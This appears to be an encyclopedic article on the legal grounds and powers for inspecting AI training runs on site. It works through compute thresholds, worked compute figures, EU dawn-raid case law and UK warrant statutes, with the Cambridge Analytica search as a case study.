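# Legal grounds and powers for on-site inspection of AI training runs

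## What an on-site inspection of a training run involves

In an on-site inspection of an AI training run, officials go to the place where a developer is training a model and examine the premises, machines, records and staff. Regulators have long inspected factories, nuclear plants and the offices of suspected cartels in this way. Few laws provide for such inspections at AI training sites, so most of the rules come from competition law, data protection, criminal procedure and arms control. How well those rules fit depends on what a training run leaves at the site, who controls it, and how much of it an authority could obtain without going there.

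### What a training run leaves at the site

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. A training run is the continuous computation that sets them. In each step, the model makes predictions from a batch of data, and software measures the error and adjusts each parameter to reduce it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training schedule of 1.2 million steps for the largest version of Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta. Thousands of chips share the work of each step and must keep exchanging results, so a single broken chip may force the whole job to restart, and Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days.

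The chips are the most obvious trace of a training run. They carry serial numbers, sit in racks and need trucks to move them. Their power draw also follows a recognisable pattern. In tests of fine-tuning, a shorter form of training that adjusts a finished model, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded power ramping up for about three minutes while the machines loaded the model and data, then swinging rapidly as the chips alternated between computing and communicating. At Meta's scale, power draw could swing by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused together to save their work.

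Network traffic between the chips is a third trace, but records of it are often short-lived. Meta's engineers logged every communication event and its duration in a ring buffer, a fixed-size store where new entries overwrite old ones. Job logs last longer. In the experiments behind *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026), the software recorded training speed at every step, and chip use, power and memory every five seconds. Operators of large runs also log failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 38,236 explicit failures that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, detected in three months on 9,600 chips.

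Because of those breakdowns, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model from which the run can resume. A series of checkpoints forms a dated history of the run. The last trace is the finished weights. Llama 3's 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive. The weights may therefore be anywhere, whereas an inspector can expect to find the chips where they were a month earlier.

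### A worked run

An example with numbers helps to fix the scale. It is illustrative and describes no actual run. Take 10^26 arithmetic operations on 16,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for AI infrastructure, puts that chip's peak at 989 × 10^12 operations a second and assumes that training achieves 40 per cent of it, or about 4 × 10^14. So:

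- 16,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^18 useful operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (6.4 × 10^18) ≈ 15.6 million seconds, or about 181 days

The chips draw 700 watts each, or 11 megawatts in total. Assuming 1.25 kilowatts per chip once the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling are included, the site draws roughly 20 megawatts. The run uses about 69 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). If its logging software took a reading from each chip every five seconds, it would produce about 50 billion readings of each quantity it tracked, far more than a team of inspectors could look through by hand.

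This is a large run by both legal standards and current practice. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and attaches extra duties to it. The example cluster would pass that threshold after 18 days. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

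If each chip did twice the useful work, the run in the example would need 8,000 chips for six months or 16,000 for three. Newer chips tend to draw more power each but use less energy per operation, so the run would also use less energy in total. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A site with ten times the capacity of the example would complete the whole run in 18 days and cross the European threshold in under two. An authority that needs a week to get permission to enter such a site would arrive after the crossing and have to rely on records of it.

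It is also somewhat unclear where a training run ends. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, the long first stage, took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training computation when European legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers now put substantial computation into later stages, such as training on reasoning tasks, and into generating artificial training data. These jobs can happen in different buildings. An inspection order that covers only pre-training could miss much of what made the model capable.

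### Operator, host, customer and landlord

A training run can involve up to four parties. The operator decides on the run and directs it. The host owns the data centre or cloud service whose machines are used. The cloud customer is whoever signed the contract for machine time, usually the operator but sometimes a subsidiary or a reseller. The landlord owns the land and the building, which the host may lease. One company can fill all four roles, and some large developers come close to doing so.

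The company that runs a data centre's equipment may not be the one that directs the training there. Engadget's *Microsoft-backed AI data center has been accused of violating federal law* describes a site in Vineland, New Jersey, that DataOne is building and that supplies computing power to Microsoft under a $17 billion deal with Nebius, a Dutch cloud company. In August 2026 journalists flew a thermal drone over the site and saw at least 45 gas generators running, for which the state environmental agency had issued no permits. The permit dispute concerns whoever runs the generators, while a question about a model in training there would concern whoever directs the training. Thermal footage of the generators doesn't help identify that party.

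Each party also holds different things. The landlord has the keys and perhaps the electricity meter. The host has serial numbers, network records and bills. The operator has the code, logs, checkpoints and, often, the only passwords that decrypt the stored data. A power over the host alone may therefore get officials into the building without letting them read the encrypted disks, and an order against the operator alone may get them the passwords but not entry.

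Who must admit inspectors depends on the wording of the statute. Article 75a of the EU AI Act, added by an amendment in 2026, lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, enter the business premises of "the operator concerned". The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. That list does not include hosts or landlords, so an order addressed to a developer does not clearly give the AI Office the right to enter the premises of the company that rents it machines. Article 75a applies to certain AI systems and does not mention training runs, but this section uses it as a recent example of how legislators draft such powers.

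### What only a visit can show

An authority can learn a good deal without visiting the site. Cloud companies already record, for billing, the type of chips a customer used, the chip-hours, how the chips were connected and the power they drew, and Ansari rates this source as usable now. An authority could compare these records with the developer's declaration. If the host billed 69 million chip-hours and the developer can account for 40 million, the remaining 29 million need explaining. But the records cover one provider at a time and leave out developers who own their machines. Ansari also notes that the compute rules of the European Union and the United States have relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

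Other remote signals are also limited as evidence. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Power readings alone cannot distinguish training from a climate simulation or a financial model, and Ansari found no published study of how often they produce false alarms.

The United States already inspects exported AI chips abroad to check where they are, not what they compute. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates document checks low in effectiveness, video inspections medium and physical visits high. Documents can be forged, and a company could replace a live video feed with a synthetic one. An inspector can make the video harder to fake by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code on the spot.

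In the inspection Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company first hands over its inventory, a rack map and the names of the staff who will be present. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, photograph them with time and location data, and report any discrepancy. These checks can still fail. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had smuggled servers to China and shown inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check credentials on arrival and test that the machines work.

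Inspectors who find 16,000 genuine chips still do not know what the chips have been computing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem into checking that declared uses of the chips were as described and checking that there were no undeclared uses. For both, they propose network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power at the machine. An independent party could then test whether the declared work accounts for the activity. Much of this equipment does not yet exist in a form that would withstand a determined cheat. Interviews with staff need no new technology, but they are less useful if staff can lie convincingly.

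Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for missing verification technology. That seems right for a few tasks. Only inspectors on site can confirm that the racks are real and that the building has no undeclared halls. They can also secure short-lived records before anyone deletes them, and question engineers before they have had time to agree on an account. For most other purposes, a visit gives better evidence of things an authority could partly learn from outside.

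### The order of powers

Legal systems generally rank investigative powers by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is the information request, a letter that asks for documents or explanations. Under Article 75a, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request but can be fined for a false answer. If the request is made by formal decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer. The AI Office has started with information requests, sending the first to providers of general-purpose models in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training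 data.

Remote access goes further because officials can examine things directly instead of relying on a description. They may log in to a system, run tests on a model or direct a video tour. For general-purpose models, Mondaq describes an evaluation by the AI Office as the next step when the written answers are insufficient.

When officials visit by consent, the occupier can usually refuse entry, choose the route they take or end the visit. The occupier can also consent in advance, as a condition of a licence or contract. Refusing entry then has consequences, even though officials do not enter by force.

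The occupier has no right to refuse a compelled inspection. Under Article 75a, which is typical, officials may enter, examine books and data in any medium, take copies, ask staff for explanations, and seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires. If someone obstructs them, national authorities must help and may call in the police. The strongest power is the forcible search, in which officers may break in if necessary and take away what they find. It belongs mainly to criminal law and normally needs a judge's warrant. Compelled inspections and forcible searches sometimes overlap, since some regulatory laws allow force after a refusal, while others allow only a fine.

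### The legal test in five parts

The further an authority moves along that scale, the more it has to justify. The details differ between countries and fields of law, but the justification usually has five parts. To illustrate them, suppose a law requires developers to report any run above 10^25 operations, and the operator of the example run has reported 8 × 10^24 operations.

1. *A legal duty that may have been breached.* Here it is the duty to notify accurately. Where no law sets a duty for training runs, an authority has to find one elsewhere, for instance in data protection or export control, and its inspection can then pursue only that breach. Curiosity about a large data centre is not enough.

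2. *A sufficient ground.* The authority needs reasons with facts behind them. It might have delivery records for 16,000 chips and meter readings of 20 megawatts over six months. Those facts fit an undeclared run of 10^26 operations, and they also fit a large scientific computing job. How strong the reasons must be varies a great deal between legal systems. Article 75a speaks of "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance" for opening an investigation, but allows the AI Office to use some of its powers before it opens one.

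3. *A necessity condition.* Milder means must have failed or be likely to fail, usually because the occupier refused access or may destroy evidence. If the host's bills would settle how many chip-hours the run used, forced entry is hard to defend. If the operator has refused to answer and its logs are about to be overwritten, the case is much better. This part of the test will shift with technology: the more reliably an authority can count chips from a distance, the harder it becomes to justify going in to count them. Not every law sets the condition so strictly. Article 75a permits "all necessary" inspections without requiring an earlier refusal.

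4. *Authorisation.* Someone with the legal power to do so must approve the entry, either a judge or a senior official. Under Article 75a the AI Office must apply to a national court where national law demands it. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not reconsider whether the inspection is needed, a question that belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

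5. *A limited scope.* The order has to state what officials are looking for, and that fixes where they may look and what they may take. In the example it might cover the job logs, checkpoints and chip records of one run over six months. In a host's data centre this limit protects outsiders too, because the next row of racks may belong to a hospital or a bank that has nothing to do with the case.

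## How strong the reasons for an inspection must be

The courts of the European Union have ruled in some detail on how strong an authority's grounds for an inspection must be, because companies often sue after dawn raids, the European Commission's surprise inspections of their offices to enforce competition law. AI companies are also subject to that law, and the Commission's current investigations extend to data centre construction, according to Mondaq's *Dawn Raids By The European Commission*. For suspicions about the training run itself, such as a missing report, the competition cases are only an analogy, but a close one, since Article 75a of the AI Act repeats much of the wording of the competition rules.

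### The breach behind the suspicion

In a country with no law on large training runs, the authorities would have no ground to enter a company's premises even if a leaked memo proved that it was training a model with 10^27 operations, because there would be no breach to suspect. Some laws allow inspections without suspicion, but an authority still needs a statute that covers the business.

The most obvious breach to suspect is an unreported training run. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the Commission within two weeks after training passes 10^25 operations, or after the provider learns that it will. To establish how much computation a run used, inspectors would look for job logs, checkpoints and the host's bills.

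Export control law already covers smuggled chips, whatever they are computing, because the offence is how they reached the building. Inspectors would need serial numbers and purchase records, and would struggle to justify opening a model checkpoint. The operator may not know about the smuggling if a host bought the chips and rented them out.

An operator might also keep training after an authority has ordered it to stop. EU data protection authorities can already ban a company from processing personal data, which would rule out training on that data, but few regulators can halt a run for other reasons. Signs that the chips are still in use would not prove that the operator had disobeyed the order, since it could have moved them to permitted work.

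The run may also be part of a crime, such as the theft of another company's code or weights. Police can search a data centre for evidence of it, as they can any other building. But training a large model is not generally a crime in itself, so the size of the run adds little to the case for such a search.

A legislature can require companies to tell the truth about their training runs without forbidding any training. Regulation 1/2003, the EU law on competition inspections, allows the Commission to fine a company up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover for a false answer to a request for information (EUR-Lex, 2009). A similar duty to answer questions about computing power truthfully would make it unlawful to lie about a training run, even if the run itself was lawful. The authority could then inspect to find out whether the company had lied.

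### Four standards and one set of facts

"Reasonable grounds to suspect" is the lowest of the common standards. The authority needs facts that a breach would plausibly explain. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a higher standard, and courts in England and Canada distinguish between the two. It requires facts that make a breach probable. Probable cause, the American standard for a criminal search warrant, means a fair probability that officers will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. American courts have refused to define it as a percentage, and they apply a looser version to administrative warrants.

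The EU courts ask whether the Commission had "sufficiently serious" indications of an infringement. This standard is close in strength to reasonable grounds to suspect. In *Roquette Frères* (2002), the Court of Justice saw no fundamental difference between a national judge's check for reasonable grounds and the EU courts' check that an inspection decision had a factual basis. In practice, the EU courts can check more thoroughly because they may call for the evidence and compare it with each part of the decision.

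In the earlier example, the operator's chip deliveries and six months of power readings would fit a run more than ten times as large as the one it reported. The operator's figure could still be true, because the cluster could perform 8 × 10^24 operations in about two weeks and the company might have spent the other five and a half months serving customers with a finished model. An engineer who worked there then tells the authority that training never stopped. The verdicts below are estimates.

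| Standard | Chip deliveries and power readings only | With the engineer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | Probably enough | Enough |
| Sufficiently serious indications | Probably enough, for the six months with readings | Enough, for the period the engineer describes |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Doubtful | Probably enough |
| Probable cause for a criminal search | Not enough | Enough only if the false report is a crime |

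The engineer's evidence makes the most difference under the belief standard, because the deliveries and power readings fit an innocent explanation about as well as a guilty one. However strong the evidence is, probable cause for a criminal search requires that the suspected conduct be a crime. If the law only imposes a regulatory fine for a false report, even a signed confession to filing one would not justify a criminal search.

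### How the Commission orders an inspection

Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission "conduct all necessary inspections" and does not mention a required level of suspicion; the courts added that requirement. The Commission can send officials with a written authorisation, under which a company may refuse the inspection, or it can adopt a formal decision, which the company must obey.

Before a formal decision, the Commission gathers information, for instance by sending written requests or interviewing people who agree to talk. It then consults the competition authority of the country concerned. The decision must state the subject matter and purpose of the inspection, the starting date, the penalties and the company's right to go to court. If the Commission expects resistance, it can arrange police help in advance, with a judge's approval where national law requires it.

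On the day, the inspectors show their identification and authorisation. They do not have to justify the inspection decision or expand on its subject, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4) of Council Regulation* (2021). A company that refuses the inspection risks a fine of up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover, and further payments of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it continues to refuse.

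The outcome of most court cases depends on the statement of subject and purpose. The Commission must name the market it thinks is affected, the kind of restriction it suspects and the company's suspected role in it. It may leave out the market's exact boundaries, the precise legal label and the dates. A comparable decision about the example run might name the site, the suspected failure to report a run above 10^25 operations, and the company's role as operator. It would probably not need to identify the model.

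Article 21 requires stronger reasons for inspecting a private home. The Commission needs a reasonable suspicion that business records are in the home and that they may help to prove a serious violation. It must explain that suspicion in the decision ordering the inspection, and a national judge must approve the inspection beforehand. The judge considers, among other things, how likely it is that the records are there. Inspectors may read and copy records, but they may not seal rooms or demand explanations.

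The rule on homes would matter for AI because the weights of a large model fit on a portable drive. To search an engineer's flat for one, an authority would need facts about the flat or the engineer, such as a log of a very large download to a personal device. A court would also have to accept that weights are business records. The Commission is preparing a regulation to update its inspection powers, and a draft is expected in the first half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *What's Happening In Dawn Raids Across Europe?*

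### What the courts have required

*Roquette Frères* concerned how much the Commission must reveal before entry. The Commission suspected the company, a French producer of an industrial cleaning chemical, of fixing prices and dividing the market with competitors. In 1998 a judge in Lille authorised entry after receiving little more than a copy of the Commission's decision. The decision described regular meetings between competitors and what they had agreed there, but not how the Commission knew about them.

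The Court of Justice held that a national judge must be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, and that the Commission must explain in some detail that it holds evidence. The judge may not demand the evidence itself. One main reason was that informants might be exposed if files circulated among national authorities. In this case, the account of the meetings was detailed enough for a judge to conclude that evidence supported it. A judge who finds the explanation inadequate must ask for more information before refusing. The judge may refuse if the suspected harm is minimal, the company's likely involvement is very limited or the evidence sought is peripheral.

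Under a similar rule for training runs, a judge might have to approve entry to a data centre without reading the engineer's statement. This would protect the engineer but make the authority's account hard to test, particularly since few judges could tell whether a claim about chip-hours was plausible.

The courts check the reasons more fully afterwards, if the company sues. The leading recent example is the General Court's 2025 judgment on Michelin, the French tyre maker. (The General Court hears such cases first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals.) The Commission had opened the case on its own initiative. It suspected tyre makers of coordinating prices, partly by signalling their intentions in public, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Court judgment reveals the extent of European Commission market surveillance* describes. Michelin argued that the Commission had too little evidence to justify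 an inspection.

The General Court examined the underlying evidence and held that indications do not have to prove an infringement, according to the case-law bulletin of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Judges must consider the indications together, because several weak ones may reinforce each other. Other readings of the facts do not make an inspection unlawful as long as the Commission's reading is plausible. The law firm Ashurst notes that innocent explanations become relevant only if the Commission decides to penalise the company. On that approach, the operator in the example could not block an inspection by pointing out that two weeks of training would also fit the power readings.

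Michelin won on one point. The court annulled the part of the Commission's decision that covered an earlier period, because it found no sufficiently serious indications for that period. Michelin said it would not appeal, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case* (2025).

Other inspection decisions have also failed in part because the Commission's evidence did not support their full scope. In the French supermarket cases, according to Covington's *General Court partially annuls dawn raid decisions* (2020), the Commission suspected Casino, Intermarché and others of exchanging information on supplier discounts and service prices, and on future commercial strategies. The General Court found adequate indications only for the discounts and prices, so it annulled the parts of the decisions that concerned strategies. In an earlier case, the Commission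 ordered an inspection of the cable makers Prysmian and Nexans that covered all electric cables, although its grounds concerned only high-voltage underwater and underground ones. PYMNTS's *E.U.: Ruling may hamper Commission's ability to seize documents in future probes* reports that the court partially annulled that decision too.

The Commission may not use evidence it gathered under an annulled decision to prove an infringement. If an AI regulator with six months of meter readings ordered an inspection of every training run since 2023, it might therefore be unable to use what it found from the earlier years.

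The supermarkets later won outright because the Commission had not properly recorded interviews with some of their suppliers, which it held before formally opening an investigation. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the duty to record applies even at that stage. Without the interviews, the remaining suspicion lacked support, so the Court annulled the decisions (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court sets aside in part the judgments of the General Court*, 2023). According to White & Case's *The EU Court of Justice annuls the inspection decisions*, the Commission had internal notes but had never asked the suppliers to check and confirm them.

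Companies that challenge inspections do not always succeed. In 2025 the General Court upheld the inspections of the fragrance maker Symrise and of Red Bull. Viktoria Robertson, a competition law professor in Vienna, told Courthouse News that the Red Bull ruling could be a sign that companies increasingly treat a challenge to the inspection decision as their first line of defence. A regulator that inspected a large AI developer should probably expect such a challenge.

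### Fishing expeditions and chance finds

The EU courts forbid fishing expeditions, in which officials search without a particular breach in mind and hope to find one. Inspectors may search only for material within the subject matter of the inspection decision, though they need not know in advance which documents they want. In an inspection over an unreported training run, for example, they could look through job logs for entries nobody had told them about, but could not read the company's messages about copyright in the hope of finding another breach.

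Inspectors sometimes find evidence of a different breach by accident. EU law has dealt with this since a 1989 case about the chemical company Dow Benelux. Inspectors need not "turn a blind eye" to such evidence, as quoted in Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission dawn raids* (2015). But Regulation 1/2003 allows the European Commission to use what it collects only for the purpose of the original inspection. The Commission can open a new inquiry based on the find, but it must obtain the evidence properly in that inquiry.

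The Commission can use evidence of a separate abuse only if its inspectors found it by accident, as it learned in the case of Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company. In March 2011 it inspected the company over suspected rebates on electricity for trains. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Dawn raids*, inspectors found documents that pointed to a separate abuse involving DUSS, a subsidiary that managed some of the company's infrastructure. The Commission then ordered further inspections to follow this up. But officials had briefed the inspectors about a complaint against DUSS just before the first inspection, and the decision ordering that inspection did not mention it.

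In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld the first inspection decision and annulled the next two, as JD Supra reports. The Commission had argued that the briefing was only background. The court seems right to have rejected this, since an authority could otherwise enter a building on its strongest suspicion and use the visit to look into weaker ones. The Commission could have avoided the problem by including the second complaint in the original decision, if it had enough evidence to support it.

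The court applied a similar limit to emails in July 2026. It held that national competition authorities may seize business emails without prior court approval, but only those related to the subject of the inspection, according to Mondaq's *Grab and Go*. A court or an independent body must first review access to phones and computers that staff also use privately.

These rules would be awkward to apply in a data centre, where one record often contains evidence on several matters. To establish how much computation a run used, inspectors would have to count the chips by reading their serial numbers. If some of those numbers matched a list of smuggled chips, the discovery would count as accidental under the Dow Benelux rule. It would seem less accidental if the export control agency had supplied the list just before the inspection. Job logs raise a similar problem because they may name the training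 data as well as the chip-hours. A law on training runs would need to specify whether inspectors may pass such findings to another agency. Regulation 1/2003 generally prohibits this, with specific exceptions such as exchanges between competition authorities.

### Whistleblowers, leaks and complaints

About half of the Commission's current competition cases began without a whistleblower or a company that had confessed in the hope of leniency. An AI regulator might struggle to open as large a share of its cases without such sources, because developers have little reason to announce how many chip-hours a training run has used, whereas tyre makers discuss prices on public calls with investors. Satellite images, power data and chip sales can provide some of the missing evidence, but the regulator will often need someone with inside knowledge to explain what the machines were doing.

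An employee who worked on the run is usually the best source. They can name the cluster, the dates and the place where the logs are kept, and the authority can check some of this against delivery records or the host's bills. But a detailed account may reveal who gave it, particularly if only a dozen people knew about the run. *Roquette Frères* helps protect the employee's identity by allowing the authority to keep the statement out of the papers it gives the judge. The supermarket ruling makes that protection harder, because the authority must record the interview if it wants to rely on it. A whistleblower who will talk only off the record can still tell officials where to look for other evidence.

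A competitor's complaint is easier to obtain but less reliable. A rival developer may be able to estimate from a model's performance that the declared computation is too low, but it also benefits if inspectors interrupt the other company's work for a week. A source with an interest in the outcome can still be useful. In the supermarket cases, the information came from the retailers' own suppliers, and the Court of Justice objected to the missing recordings, not to the use of suppliers as sources.

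Leaked documents need more checking than they once did, because anyone with a language model can produce a convincing internal memo. An authority should look for details that an outsider could not have guessed and that it can confirm elsewhere, such as a delivery date or the number of racks in a hall. It should also find out whether its sources are independent, because three news articles based on the same leaked slide count as one indication.

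Some reports will still be false. In the supermarket cases, the court looked at the information the Commission held on the date it adopted the decisions. By that logic, an inspection stays lawful if the authority had good reason to believe a tip that later proves untrue. Equally, even a major discovery cannot make a decision lawful if it lacked grounds at the start. An anonymous email with no supporting evidence would meet none of the four standards. The authority could still use it as a reason to send the operator a request for information, and a reply that contradicted the delivery records might then give it grounds for an inspection.

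## Refusal of access and risk of destruction as conditions for forced entry

Many laws allow an authority to force entry only if doing so is necessary, even when it has good reasons to suspect a breach. The United Kingdom's statutes specify in unusual detail when a refusal of access, or a risk that the occupier will destroy evidence, meets this condition. None of them mentions training runs, but one covers any run that uses personal data, and the others would apply if an authority suspected the operator of a crime or a breach of competition law.

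### Why suspicion is not enough

A search intrudes on the occupier even if officials find nothing, and human rights law requires the intrusion to be proportionate to its purpose. The Law Commission's *Search Warrants* (2018), a consultation paper from the body that proposes law reform in England and Wales, uses the term "accessibility conditions" for the reasons investigators could not get the material without a warrant. Some statutes require the judge to be satisfied that such a reason exists, while others require only reasonable grounds to believe or suspect it.

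In some specialised investigations, a court can first order a person to hand over the material. If the person disobeys, that is enough for a warrant. Investigators may skip the order if they have good reason to fear that the person would destroy the material if asked for it.

A few laws, mostly those on dangerous or illegally held items, allow forced entry without a refusal of access or a risk of destruction. Under the Theft Act 1968, police looking for stolen goods need only reasonable cause to believe that someone has them. This power already covers stolen AI chips, but it does not clearly cover copied weights, because English law does not treat information as property that can be stolen. A legislature that banned the possession of certain chips or models could take the same approach, and officers would then need to show only that the items were in the building.

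The police are supposed to try consent first, even where the law does not require it. The College of Policing's *Search powers, and obtaining and executing search warrants* tells officers to consider whether they could obtain the evidence through voluntary disclosure.

### Three statutes

Section 8 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* is the general search power for criminal investigations in England and Wales. A magistrate may issue a warrant if there are reasonable grounds for believing that someone has committed an indictable offence (one serious enough for a jury trial) and that the premises contain relevant evidence of substantial value. At least one of four access conditions must also apply:

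- The police cannot practicably contact anyone entitled to let them in.
- They can contact someone entitled to let them in, but nobody entitled to give them access to the evidence.
- Nobody will let them in without a warrant.
- A delay at the door could defeat or seriously harm the purpose of the search.

The second condition suits a rented data centre, where the host can let the police in but only the operator can decrypt the disks. It applies only if the police cannot reach the operator. If they reach the operator and it refuses access, they need to rely on another condition. The third will often apply, because a host that is careful with its customers' data will want to see a warrant before letting anyone in.

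Section 8 does not cover confidential business records. The police normally have to ask a judge to order the holder to produce them, and can get a warrant only if that is impracticable. Records that a host keeps in confidence for a customer are probably in this category, so the police would usually have to ask the host for job logs before they could search for them.

Schedule 15 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* covers a training run if the training data includes personal data, as the text used for large language models generally does. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, may apply to a judge for a warrant if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and to suspect that the premises hold evidence of it. The Commissioner must normally first give the occupier seven days' written notice demanding access. The occupier must then have unreasonably refused, either by keeping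 officials out or by letting them in and blocking their work. The occupier must also have had notice of the application and a chance to address the judge.

The judge can waive these requirements if meeting them would defeat the object of the entry, or if the Commissioner needs access urgently. The Schedule therefore covers the case of an operator that would wipe its disks on receiving the letter, but the Commissioner has to persuade a judge that the risk is real.

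Seven days' notice is longer than some newer laws require. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, can enter business premises for certain investigations on two working days' notice under a 2024 power reproduced in Better Regulation's *Power to enter business premises without a warrant* (2024).

For suspected cartels and similar breaches, the CMA relies on section 28 of the Competition Act 1998, *Power to enter business premises under a warrant*. It can obtain a warrant in three situations, all of which require reasonable grounds to suspect that the premises hold relevant documents or give access to them. In the first, the company has not produced documents that the CMA demanded. In the second, the CMA has not demanded the documents but has reasonable grounds to suspect that a request would lead someone to conceal, remove, tamper with or destroy them.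 In the third, an officer has tried and failed to enter under a milder power.

The words "accessible from" are a recent addition to section 28. The Law Commission's *Search warrants* (2020) warned that investigators lacked effective powers over data on remote servers, and Better Regulation's *Production of information authorised by warrant* (2024) sets out the amendment that added them. An AI developer's office may contain no training records, only laptops that can reach them, but in a competition case a warrant for the office now extends to documents on a rented cluster elsewhere.

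### The delay at Cambridge Analytica

The Information Commissioner searched Cambridge Analytica in 2018 under an older Act with much the same rules on notice and refusal. The Commissioner suspected the company, a political consultancy in London, of using Facebook users' data unlawfully.

On 7 March the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) demanded access to the company's premises at midday on 15 March. The company replied on 14 March that it wanted to help but needed time, and the next day it promised documents by 29 March. The ICO found this too slow and asked to enter on 21 March. On the evening of 19 March, before her office had applied for a warrant, the Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, announced on Channel 4 News that it would apply for one.

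The application went first to a High Court judge, who asked whether he had the power to hear it, since the Act gave that power to circuit and district judges. Anthony Leonard, a circuit judge, then granted the warrant late on Friday 23 March. *The Information Commissioner's Office -v- SCL Elections Ltd* (Leonard, 2018) sets out the correspondence and his reasons. According to SecurityWeek, about 18 officers entered at around 8 p.m., less than an hour after the ruling.

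Sixteen days had passed since the first letter and four since the television interview. ICLR's *Weekly Notes* (2018), a digest of legal news, described the wait for a judge as "somewhat alarming" and asked what would happen to the data in the meantime. The ICO could have tried to use the Act's exception for urgent cases and for those where notice would defeat the purpose, but Leonard noted that it had not.

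It is not clear that the delay did any damage. The deletions that the ICO (2020) described in its final letter to Parliament happened before it. In early 2016, staff searched the servers for the Facebook data to delete it, and in April 2017 they ran scripts that erased more from databases, backup files and Amazon's cloud. The company also planned to move its data abroad, out of the ICO's reach, but stopped trading before it could do so. Investigators eventually examined 31 servers, 42 laptops and computers, and 700 terabytes of data, although several of the devices were encrypted or damaged.

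The company had argued that a search was pointless because the Facebook data was gone. Leonard disagreed because traces such as metadata might remain. An operator that claimed to have deleted its checkpoints could expect a similar answer. The storage system might still list the checkpoints' names, sizes and dates, which would help show how long the run had lasted.

### Whether secrecy implies destruction

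A company that breaks the law in secret has an obvious motive to destroy the evidence. In 2024 the High Court considered whether an authority can rely on this motive alone or must also show that a particular person is likely to act on it.

The dispute began in October 2023, when the CMA asked the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, for four warrants in a suspected cartel case. Three were for business premises of Sika and Master Builders Solutions, which supply construction chemicals, and the fourth was for the home of a man known in the proceedings as Mr X. The tribunal granted the first three, inferring from the secrecy of the suspected cartel that someone would hide or destroy documents. It refused the fourth because, for a home, particularly one shared with other people, it wanted some evidence that Mr X had a propensity to destroy documents.

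The CMA no longer needed the warrant but challenged the principle. The condition on destruction in section 28A, *Power to enter domestic premises under a warrant*, has the same wording as the one in section 28, and the CMA argued that it must have the same meaning. The CMA accepted that a home calls for closer scrutiny. But one of its senior directors said in evidence that it would very rarely have proof of an individual's propensity to destroy evidence, especially at the start of an investigation, when it usually needs the warrant. The CMA also pointed to cartel members' use of disposable phones and encrypted channels.

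Neither the tribunal nor the companies took part, so the court heard the opposing arguments from an independent barrister, Naina Patel. Patel argued that many people might destroy documents in an office, but in a home the risk comes almost entirely from the occupier, who may be only a witness. The fines and most damages claims fall on companies, so individuals have less to gain from destroying evidence. They also risk incriminating themselves, because a court could infer guilt if documents disappeared from their home.

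*CMA v CAT Final Judgment* (Flaux, 2024) held that the tribunal had gone too far, and that secrecy may be enough to justify searching a home without separate evidence of propensity, depending on the person's position in the company and role in the cartel. The court's *Sealed order* corrects only the view that something more is "always" necessary, so a judge may still ask for more in a particular case. The ruling is also weaker authority on business premises than it may appear, because nobody disputed the tribunal's inference about the offices and the court did not have to test it.

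The case applies to training runs only by analogy. The best argument for following it is that destruction is irreversible and an authority can seldom know in advance what an engineer will do. The main argument against following it is that it lets the same facts satisfy two conditions. If suspicion of a hidden breach always proves a risk of destruction, the necessity condition doesn't limit the use of force in the cases where authorities most want to use it.

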